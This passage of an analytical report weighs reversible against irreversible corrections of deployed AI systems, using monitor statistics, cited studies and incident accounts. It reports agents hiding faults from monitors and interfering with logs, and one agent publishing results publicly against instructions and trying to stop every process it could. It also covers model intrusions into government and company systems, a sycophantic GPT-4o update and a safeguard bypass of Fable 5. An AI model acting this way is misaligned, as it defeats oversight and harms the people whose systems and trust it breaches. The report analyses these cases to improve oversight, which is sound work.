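Here p is the share of attempts that fail. The time saved is an average over all failures, including those the monitor misses. The main results for the first model, OpenVLA-OFT, come from tasks with added disturbances, where 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor watched for a lack of progress and caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a restart at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Stopping failures early then saved about 0.079 per failure, while each false alarm cost about 1.24:

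f* = 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms added 0.08 restarts per completed task. For the second model, π0.5, the false-alarm rate was 7.04%, compared with a break-even rate of 0.45%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have had to limit false alarms to between 2% and 3.3% of successful attempts to break even.

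The monitors in the study passed 61 of 75 tests across five common measures of accuracy and timing. But they passed none of the 15 tests of whether acting on their alarms led to lower losses than never intervening. On the first model, a rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 led to about the same losses as never intervening, and lower losses than the progress monitor.

Alarms often came too late to help. Only 14 of the first model's 66 failures had any point from which simply continuing had a reasonable chance of success, and in those 14 the last such point came at about step 44. The choice of correction also mattered. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes released the object, and backed away, raised the number of recoverable failures to 33. Using it instead of a restart cut the extra penalty for acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but acting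 on them still showed no clear gain over doing nothing. But on a deliberately weakened version of the model, the same recovery reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

Stopping did help in some cases where failures were common. One monitor reduced losses in three of six tests on the weakened model, most of all where 34% of attempts failed. The main results also depend on the failures being harmless. Each was a simulated task that ran out of time, so stopping early could save only time. If a failing robot had been about to injure someone, the break-even rate would have been far higher.

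The same calculation works for the insurer, with the costs from the first example.

| Correction at a single alarm | Highest false-alarm rate at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Pause, compared with doing nothing | 12.7% |
| Deletion, compared with doing nothing | 0.5% |
| Deletion, compared with a pause | 0.04% |

The best argument for matching corrections to evidence is that the same alarm can justify one correction but not another. At 5%, the insurer's monitor is good enough to justify a pause but far too poor to justify a deletion.

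The amount of evidence needed also depends on the harm that a milder correction leaves in place. Deletion costs less than a pause when the chance of a fault exceeds

(D − c) / (D − c + h)

where D is the cost of deleting a sound model, c is the cost of pausing one, and h is what the company loses if it pauses a faulty agent instead of deleting it. This gives the earlier thresholds of 96% for the first example, where h was 4, and 14% for the broker example, where h was 600. An operator that fixed one level of certainty for all deletions would set it much too high for some faults or much too low for others.

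### Faults too rare to calibrate on

All these methods need past cases. The insurer's agent develops three or four faults a year, and a serious one may never have happened before. Suppose three faults have occurred and the monitor caught all three. A monitor that detects only 37% of faults would catch all three 5% of the time, so the insurer cannot safely assume that its monitor detects 90%. If the detection rate were 37%, the chance of a fault after three independent alarms would be 80%, which is too low to justify deletion under the first cost example.

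False alarms are easier to study because sound behaviour is plentiful, but the company may still have to wait a long time. Deletion after three alarms beats a pause only if a sound agent triggers three alarms in a row less than about once in 3,300 checks. Even if this never happened, the company would need roughly 9,800 checks to be 95% sure that the true rate was low enough, which would take 27 years at one check a day.

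Requiring proof of safety does not solve the problem either. If the agent sends one letter in 10,000 to a dangerous address, a random sample of 64 letters has a 0.6% chance of including one, and the average error rate would look excellent.

The company could create artificial faults and see whether the monitor finds them. Lamaakal and colleagues trained their controller to recognise types of drift on 200 artificial episodes for each dataset. Artificial faults can show that a monitor misses obvious problems, but they include only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new cases. *RESCUE* reports that one monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% when tested on other tasks.

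An operator facing a rare and grave fault may have to act on an argument about what could happen, without having measured how likely it is. Supporters of this position can accept that for a pause, which needs little evidence. To delete the system, they would have to relax their standard or wait for evidence that might not appear until the harm occurs.

### Systems that behave differently when watched

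Evidence is also a poor guide if the agent behaves well whenever it can tell it is being checked. Suppose one fault in five is hidden in this way, and an agent with a hidden fault triggers alarms no more often than a sound one. Before any check, the chance of a hidden fault is 0.2%, and no number of clear checks will lower it. If the company matches its corrections to the alarms, it will respond most mildly to the faults its agent hides best.

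Adjusting caution after each action could make this worse. Overman and Bayati's guarantee holds in adversarial conditions, but only for losses that the operator observes. A harmful action that nobody notices counts as a loss of zero, so λ falls and the agent gets slightly more freedom each time it conceals one.

Random checks of finished work are harder to evade. The controller that Lamaakal and colleagues describe chooses which cases to examine after the model has dealt with them, so a model could not behave well only in the cases that are examined. The insurer could similarly telephone customers about randomly chosen merges from the previous week. These checks work for harm that a reviewer can recognise afterwards. They also have to cover the agent's real work, since an agent that runs on copied records during a pause may recognise the test.

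The company can also treat interference with the monitor as evidence of a hidden fault. Suppose logs go missing in 0.1% of checks on ordinary agents and in 5% of checks on an agent that is hiding a fault. One missing log then raises the chance of a hidden fault from 0.2% to about 9%. In the first cost example, that is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify deleting the model.

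## Does acting before an alarm work better than acting after one?

An operator that responds to alarms has to wait for the first one, however well it weighs them. Acting earlier, on a schedule or a forecast, avoids that wait but often means correcting a system that has nothing wrong with it.

Most of the seven studies below compare acting on a schedule with acting on an alarm, or early warnings with late ones, in systems ranging from loan models to a simulated aircraft. Their results conflict, mostly because delays and costs differed widely between studies. None directly tests whether corrections should be limited to reversible ones, which would require giving a controller only reversible corrections and varying how late, how often and how accurately its monitor reports.

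### The best case for each strategy

Acting early is most attractive when harm compounds. This argument comes from complexity theory, the study of systems whose parts keep affecting one another, and has found support in AI governance. In such a system, the effects of a small fault can make the fault worse, so an operator that waits for clear evidence may face a far bigger problem than it could have stopped earlier. Letting a fault run for 20 hours instead of 5 does four times the damage if the hourly harm stays constant, but 15 times the damage if the hourly harm doubles every 5 hours. The insurer's wrong merges could compound if the agent used one wrongly merged record as evidence for the next merge.

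Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose software that supervises AI agents while they work. They argue that a purely reactive system detects a violation only after the harm occurs, so an operator whose mistakes would be serious has to watch whether the risk is rising. Their software may tighten limits by itself, but only a human may loosen them.

Anthropic's "bumpers" essay makes the case for catching and fixing faults as they appear. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can prevent a fault they have not imagined, whereas a fault that has appeared gives engineers something specific to fix. The approach suits harm that grows slowly and leaves visible signs, but not harm that is instant and permanent, like the payments in Nagaraj and Lee's model.

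### Fewer false alarms or shorter delays

An operator that waits for alarms has to decide how much evidence the monitor needs before it raises one. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms, but real faults then last longer.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that makes this trade-off easy to calculate. A classifier receives one old and one recent piece of data and guesses which is recent. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. The evidence starts at 1 and follows the same formula as in *Learn then Bet*, so each correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong guess by about 0.54.

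The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%. The table shows roughly how long the monitor would then take to detect a real change.

| Highest chance of a false alarm | Evidence required | Steps to an alarm if the classifier is always right | Steps if it is right 80% of the time |
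|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 25 | 51 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays detection by about 6 more steps with a perfect classifier and about 13 with the weaker one. A better monitor therefore shortens the added delay, but even a perfect one doesn't eliminate it. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm a false alarm causes and how fast a real fault does damage.

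### A reset every 12.6 hours

Suppose the insurer can reload a trusted version of its agent on a schedule. The costs here are invented and separate from those in the earlier examples. The agent develops one fault every 100 days on average, and a fault does 30 units of harm an hour. A scheduled reset costs 1 unit, and pausing the agent after an alarm costs 4. The calculation assumes that either correction always clears the fault.

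If the company resets the agent every T hours, a fault begins on average halfway between two resets and lasts T/2 hours. The daily cost is

24/T + 0.01 × 30 × T/2 = 24/T + 0.15T

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √160, or about 12.6 hours. The company then loses about 3.8 a day, half from resets and half from harm.

The reactive strategy uses the monitor from the earlier examples, which catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on a sound agent. With daily checks and an 8-hour response, a fault lasts 22.7 hours on average, and the company loses 6.8 a day to harm and 0.24 a day to pauses. With checks every six hours and a 2-hour response, a fault lasts 5.7 hours on average.

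| Strategy | Average length of a fault | Harm per day | Corrections per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every 12.6 hours | 6.3 hours | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Daily checks, 8-hour response | 22.7 hours | 6.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Six-hourly checks, 2-hour response | 5.7 hours | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The schedule does much better than the slow monitor and somewhat worse than the fast one. With daily checks, the schedule would do better than alarms even if staff responded instantly, because the wait for the next check is too long. With checks every six hours, alarms do better as long as staff respond within about six hours. If each reset added less than about 0.45 to the total, the schedule would do better than even the fast monitor. These totals exclude the cost of running the monitor and reviewing its alarms.

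The company could also wait for two alarms in a row before pausing. If the monitor's errors are independent, six-hourly checks would cause a needless pause about once in 100 days instead of once in five. But an average fault would last about 13 hours, and the total would rise from 2.5 to 4.0. Waiting for the second alarm is better only if a pause costs more than about 12. An operator whose corrections are easy to undo can therefore accept more false alarms in order to catch faults sooner.

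The result depends heavily on the assumption that a reset clears the fault. If one fault in 50 survived every reset and lasted 30 days, until a customer complained, the schedule would cost an extra 4.3 a day, more than doubling its total. Such a fault might come from the training data and be present in every saved version.

A monitor that missed one fault in 50 would add the same 4.3 to the reactive strategy, raising the fast monitor's total to 6.8. Adding a weekly reset would lower that total to about 3.2, because the missed faults would last three and a half days on average instead of 30. Combining monitoring with resets makes sense whenever the faults the monitor misses are different from those that survive a reset.

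### Schedules that did better than alarms

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a fixed schedule with two reactive rules in 3,933 runs. Each policy corrected an ordinary classification model by retraining it, up to 5, 10 or 20 times per data stream. The schedule spaced the retrainings evenly. One reactive rule retrained the model when its recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate. In the main comparison, conditions changed halfway through an artificial stream of 10,000 cases, and the model learned nothing between retrainings. The table shows its accuracy after the change.

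| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did clearly better than the reactive rules when conditions changed abruptly or gradually. The rules did better when conditions switched every 1,000 cases, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

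False alarms explain much of the error-threshold rule's poor performance. It used between 66% and 77% of its budget before anything had changed. When retrained models took effect quickly, it averaged 11.7 retrainings before an abrupt change and none afterwards. Slower deployment helped because the system allowed only one retraining at a time, which stopped the rule from wasting its budget. Accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly better than the schedule's average. Limiting how often the rule could act might therefore have removed most of the schedule's advantage.

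ADWIN used only 30% of its retraining budget when the change was gradual, because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger the test. Yet on a fraud dataset that Dasari tried and rejected, false alarms used up its whole budget in 51 of 54 trial settings. The error threshold was just as inconsistent. With identical settings, it used all five retrainings before the change in two artificial streams, but kept all five until after it in a third.

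These results apply only partly to the insurer. The insurer can pause its agent as many times as it likes, so a false alarm today does not stop it from responding tomorrow. But a company with one copy of its model can delete it only once, and a single false alarm can use up that chance.

Dasari's models were also simple, and the correct answers arrived immediately. Delays would probably have hurt the reactive rules further, as Dasari expects. When the models also learned a little from every case, no policy outperformed never retraining by a worthwhile margin. Schedules had a flaw too, because the system skipped every second retraining if each one took 520 steps and was due every 500.

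Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied a correction that is far easier to undo. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each in which language models played a student with ADHD. Over a long conversation, the models gradually stop behaving like the character. The correction was a reminder that the model saw for only one reply, so it left the model unchanged. Some conversations received reminders at three fixed points. In others, four language models scored the student's symptoms every four turns, and the software sent a reminder when the score moved about 4.3 points on a 54-point scale.

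Without reminders, the score fell by 2.39 points per check after the point when corrections could have begun. Repeating the whole character description slowed the fall to 1.56 points when done on a schedule and 1.47 when done in response to drift. A two-sentence reminder slowed it to 1.86 on a schedule and 1.74 in response to drift. Waiting for drift therefore did slightly better, but the differences may be due to chance, and the drift-triggered groups also typically received four or five reminders rather than three.

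Another group received instructions tailored to whatever the student was getting wrong, and its score fell by only 0.32 points per check. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. However, they tested tailored instructions only in response to drift, so nobody knows how well these would work on a schedule. Drift was also normal in these conversations, so a scheduled reminder was seldom wasted. An operator whose agent fails once in 100 days would waste far more of them.

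### Alarms that did better than schedules

In the 2024 study by Hindy and colleagues, acting after an alarm usually worked better than acting before one. The system was a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. Sometimes the camera image deteriorated or the aircraft arrived at an unfamiliar airport. One monitor checked the images and another checked the aircraft's position and heading errors, so the operator could tell which problem had occurred. The remedy was to replace a bad camera or, for a new airport, to retrain the model with more weight on recent data.

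The comparison policy applied both remedies on a schedule. When changes and maintenance each came every 100 steps on average, the aircraft's average error was 0.259 with alarms and 0.301 with the schedule. When maintenance was twice as frequent, the schedule had the lower error, at 0.248 compared with 0.281 for alarms. But the schedule still led to 3.8 crashes per 1,000 steps, and the alarms led to none.

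Timing probably explains the crashes. Alarms took about 15 steps on average to detect a deteriorating image and 22 to detect a new airport, while errors after a change could build up to a crash within 45 steps. Even maintenance every 50 steps sometimes came too late. A shorter interval might have prevented those crashes too, but would have required replacing the camera even more often. The monitors were also unusually good, with no misses or false alarms in an earlier test of 100 trials, which an operator with an unreliable monitor cannot expect.

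The right correction reduced error much more than the wrong one. With a deteriorating image, the average error was 0.885 if nobody acted, 0.428 after the wrong correction and 0.175 after the right one. An operator that acts before any alarm has no diagnosis, so it must either guess or apply every correction at once.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also favour triggered corrections. They used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to test models that predict which borrowers will default. One policy retrained the model every year. A selective policy retrained it only when the data had changed a lot. When the data had changed moderately, this policy adjusted the predicted probabilities if they had become inaccurate, and when the data had changed little, it did nothing. With the cost of each retraining set at 5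 and each adjustment at 1, the selective policy cost about 73% less. It was also steadier from year to year, but its model was modestly worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

That saving is partly due to hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of thresholds on the same years they used to judge the results, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. Their measure of success also rewards steadiness, which a consistently mediocre model can achieve. Dasari used what appear to be the same loan records and found the schedule more accurate (70.4%) than the reactive rules (66.7% and 69.2%). The two results are compatible because Dasari gave every policy the same budget and measured accuracy, while Rahman and Tabassum counted the retrainings that a selective policy could avoid.

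### What happens when nobody calls for help

How well a reactive strategy works depends on how reliably its alarm detects failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied AI agents that write a program to do a task, improve it, and then leave it to run alone. Some agents also had to write checks to detect when the program's assumptions stopped holding. The researchers then changed the program's environment and tested whether the checks detected the failures that followed.

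The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% of failures in Seaquest, a submarine game, 64% in managing a simulated computing service, and 89% in compiling reports from several apps. In one Seaquest program, a check confirmed that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. After a change made divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check never ran. An operator would have seen no alarm, even though the program was no longer rescuing anyone.

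The main limit was detection, because Codex could usually repair the failures its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 37 in the computing service. They then replayed ten-day deployments in which the change came before the fourth day, and measured how much of its normal output each deployment kept.

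| What calls the agent back | Seaquest | Computing service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 37% |
| The program's own checks | 46% | 56% |
| A general monitor trained on normal runs | 81% | 83% |
| A perfectly timed call on the day of the change | 86% | 83% |

A perfect repairer relying on the program's own checks would have added only 1 to 3 percentage points. Delay reduced output because a failed program produced almost nothing. Failing Seaquest programs kept about 5% of their normal performance, and repaired ones kept 81%. At those rates, each day of delay would lose about three-quarters of a day's normal output.

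The general monitor's speed came with needless calls. Across all changes to the computing service, including harmless ones, it called the agent in 83% of deployments, compared with 42% for the program's own checks. If each call reduced output by the equivalent of a full day, the general monitor would still preserve 81% of normal output, compared with 70% for the program's checks. The program's checks would preserve more only if each call reduced output by more than 3.7 days' worth.

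Cao and colleagues did not test scheduled calls, so their experiment supports acting quickly but does not show that an operator should act before any alarm. Each deployment also allowed only one repair session, which an early false alarm could use up. If calls before the change had not used up the session, the general monitor's advantage in Seaquest would have fallen from 35 points to 21. As with Dasari's budgets, much of the damage from false alarms came from a limit on corrections.

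After the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the checks in new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. Three other models still missed at least 84% of failures in the report-writing task. An operator can therefore try to improve its alarms before giving up on them, but it has to test whether they improved.

### Acting on a forecast

Acting on a forecast should in theory work better than acting on a schedule, which doesn't depend on the state of the system. A forecast lets the operator act early only when trouble is likely.

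Marín and Chaudhary give an example in which an agent decides 500 loan applications and gradually becomes biased, until it rejects applicants from a minority group 26 percentage points more often than other applicants. After 300 applications the gap is 15.6 points, and their software tightens its limits. Without that correction, a standard statistical test would have raised an alarm about 108 applications later, at application 408, and the gap would have passed the software's 25-point maximum at about application 481.

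Marín and Chaudhary's example is a projection, not an experiment, and it uses assumed numbers and bias that grows in a straight line. The early correction came from a separate, stricter limit on the observed gap rather than from a forecast. Their forecasting measure combines three signs of health, and two were still good, so it put the danger more than 1,200 applications away. In effect, the example compares a sensitive alarm with a less sensitive one.

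The sensitive alarm is faster because it triggers on weaker evidence. By application 300, only about 36 applicants had come from the minority group. If the agent treated both groups equally, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 15% of the time. In the projection the bias is real, so acting early does no harm. An operator running many fair agents would tighten the limits on some of them unnecessarily, and the example doesn't show how often.

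Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested forecasts on real models, using a language model to predict the results of an agent's action before the agent took it. In one setting, the agent could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In a stricter setting, a guard blocked any action whose predicted results were dangerous and prompted the agent to propose another. The researchers ran both settings, and a third without predictions, on four agent models doing office-type computer work and simulated household tasks.

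In the computer work, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but task completion fell for three of them, by up to 8.4 points. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be both safe and successful rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. Optional advice was even less useful, and made two of the four models slightly less safe in the computer work.

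The forecasts were often poor. Many predictors were accurate overall because most actions are harmless, but they missed a large share of the dangerous ones, and several got much worse when predicting more than one action ahead. The extra predictions also meant that, with blocking, the models processed 6.3 times as much text in the computer work and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

Some of the benefit did not come from the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text in place of the predicted consequences, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that is repeatedly interrupted has fewer chances to do harm, but also gets less done. These results are good evidence that an operator should compare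 any forecast with a simple control, such as blocking the same number of actions at random, before adopting it.

### Why the results differ

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly harm develops. In the aircraft study, the alarm usually came more than 20 steps before a crash. With the insurer's slow monitor, a fault can do damage for nearly a day before it is detected. An operator can estimate both the delay and the speed of the harm before choosing a strategy, although a new kind of fault may cause harm faster than any on record.

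Needless corrections had almost no downside in the persona study, where an operator could send reminders all day. They were a problem in Dasari's experiments, because each one used up part of a fixed budget, and in *RESCUE*, where acting on a monitor with a 7% false-alarm rate did more harm than never intervening. When faults are rare, correcting on a schedule leads to far more needless corrections than correcting when a monitor raises an alarm. The insurer would make nearly 700 corrections a year to deal with three or four faults if it reset the system every 12.6 hours.

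Whether a correction fixes the fault can matter more than when it is made. In the persona study, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.8 points between checks when the model received its full description, and fell by 5.2 when it did not. This reminder reduced the problem for a few turns without fixing it, so a correction of this kind works better repeated often than made once at a well-chosen time. Codex's repairs usually lasted through the remaining days of the replay, so it made sense there to correct once, as soon as possible after the change.

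Forecasts are useful only if they predict dangerous moments better than a fixed schedule does. The insurer may be able to make such forecasts in special cases, such as when it imports a customer list full of duplicates. When a fault has no known cause, the insurer has little to base a forecast on, and acting early on a schedule is probably better.

### When an early correction is affordable

Suppose the company is about to import that list. It could stop all merges until staff have checked the list, which costs 4, or let the agent carry on and wait for an alarm. With daily checks and an 8-hour response, a fault would cost about 680 in harm plus 4 for the pause that ends it. If p is the chance that the import causes a fault, pausing first is cheaper when

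4 < 684p, so p > 0.6%

A forecast can therefore be wrong more than 99 times out of 100 and still justify the pause. With the faster monitor, a fault would cause total damage of 174, and the threshold for pausing rises to 2.3%. Better monitoring makes early action less necessary because waiting does less damage.

Now suppose the only early correction is to delete the model, and replacing a sound one costs 1,000. Even if the company treats a model that would have developed a fault as worthless, deletion is cheaper than waiting for the slow monitor only when

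1,000(1 − p) < 684p, so p > 59%

Few forecasts of rare faults are reliable enough to justify an irreversible correction before an alarm, but a much less reliable forecast can justify a reversible one.

Acting before an alarm works only if the company later reverses the correction. A pause that lasts 25 days, as in the earlier example, causes a loss of 100 and raises the threshold from 0.6% to about 15%. An early pause is especially likely to last too long because, without an alarm, there is no specific fault to repair that would show the danger has passed. The company could instead tie the restart to a definite event, such as staff finishing their check of the list.

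Small irreversible losses also add up when corrections are frequent. If each of the 700 yearly resets had a 1% chance of destroying something the company could not restore, such as the only record of a half-finished merge, the company would suffer about seven such losses a year. Scheduled retraining that overwrites the previous model is worse, because every run is an irreversible correction. An operator that acts on a schedule therefore has more reason than most to test its backups.

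Acting early can also leave the company unable to tell whether it needed to act. If it pauses merges during the import and nothing goes wrong, there may have been no fault to prevent. Staff can find out by letting the agent process a copy of the list that is not connected to the live records. If the agent merges the copy correctly year after year, the company can stop pausing merges during imports.

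## What happened when developers corrected deployed systems

The argument for reversible corrections holds only if the operator can make one before most of the harm is done and will lift it once the danger has passed. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rolled back, suspended or retired models that people were using. These cases give some idea of how far both conditions are met, though much of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

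### A rollback over a long weekend

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

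The first correction came about three days after the fault began, and the rollback was complete after about five. OpenAI could move this fast because it still had the older version and did not have to understand the fault first. Four days after starting the rollback, it had only an "early assessment" that the cause was several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

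Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests it relied on measured sycophancy. The update's training drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model that has learned to please its users will do well in such a trial, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was sound.

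The rollback could not undo advice that users had already followed, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal matters. OpenAI could have restored the withdrawn update but announced no plan to do so, so the correction was permanent in practice. Reversibility was still useful because OpenAI could act on two days of feedback and would have lost little if that feedback had been misleading.

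### A pause that ended with a changed model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After several such incidents OpenAI paused access and later restored it to a limited group. OpenAI gave no date for the pause, but the model had been back in use for several weeks by 20 July.

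The published results came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by a rival model, Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did no obvious harm and may have helped the contest. If the model had published a customer's files instead, closing the page would also have come too late.

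During the pause, OpenAI trained the model further so that it retained its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to evade a limit, it pauses that session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions. It can use a sensitive monitor here because a false alarm causes only a short wait.

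Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. That seems more serious than OpenAI's rating suggests. Replaying old incidents also reveals little about how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of fault.

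On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious evasion since the model's return. This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed one. At the time, it did not yet know that an experimental model had broken into an Australian government website a month earlier.

### Faults discovered after the event

The website was a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the model gained access to non-public files while working on a test question about spending on medicines. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that the access was unauthorised and that the company should have handled its response better.

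Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the portal's weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

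OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI said it spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The report was still inaccurate after the extra month. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of September, OpenAI was saying the model had accessed credentials, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times'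 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI could not have prevented the June intrusion by pausing or even erasing the model in August. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, so the damage was probably limited. But the model had already read the files, and other intruders could have used the same weakness during the 84 days when the agency didn't know about it. Warning the agency quickly would have helped more than any correction to the model.

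OpenAI has since restricted its test systems' access to outside networks and begun monitoring models for unauthorised internet activity as they train. These changes allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is much faster than 84 days, though the 48 hours may be counted from when OpenAI noticed the hack, rather than from when it happened.

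It also took days to attribute the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a security test between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. Even when pausing agents is easy, a company cannot decide to do it in response to an attack it does not know they are carrying out.

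Both intrusions took place during internal training or testing. Products that customers are using can also cause harm that they cannot undo, although usually on a smaller scale. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, highlighted an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant had removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse this.

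### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

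Researchers at Amazon raised the alarm after bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the government's order a misunderstanding. When Anthropic later tested other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including several older and weaker ones.

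If those tests are right, the suspension gave little protection against this technique, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product while customers waited to use it. A bypass that produces harmless output may also be a sign of others that would produce harmful output. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the alarm was false.

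The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports the return. The suspension had lasted 19 days. Customers could use Anthropic's other models during that time, which must have reduced the disruption, but restoring Fable 5 did not make up for work they had delayed or abandoned.

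Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic can refine the filter and says it will. Until then, users face a smaller restriction than the suspension because of an alarm that Anthropic considers minor.

### Who ended the pauses

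OpenAI also paused training twice in the months after the Hugging Face attack. A training pause delays future models but leaves customers with the ones they already use, so most of the burden falls on the company. It therefore differs from correcting a deployed system, although it gives some evidence on whether companies restart what they stop.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and OpenAI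 had announced the pause by 25 September, so this second pause lasted six to eleven days.

| What stopped | Was it a deployed system? | Length of the pause | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's long-horizon model | Yes, but only inside the company | Not published | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 19 days | US government, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training for release, August | No | Two weeks | OpenAI |
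| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | No | 6 to 11 days | OpenAI |

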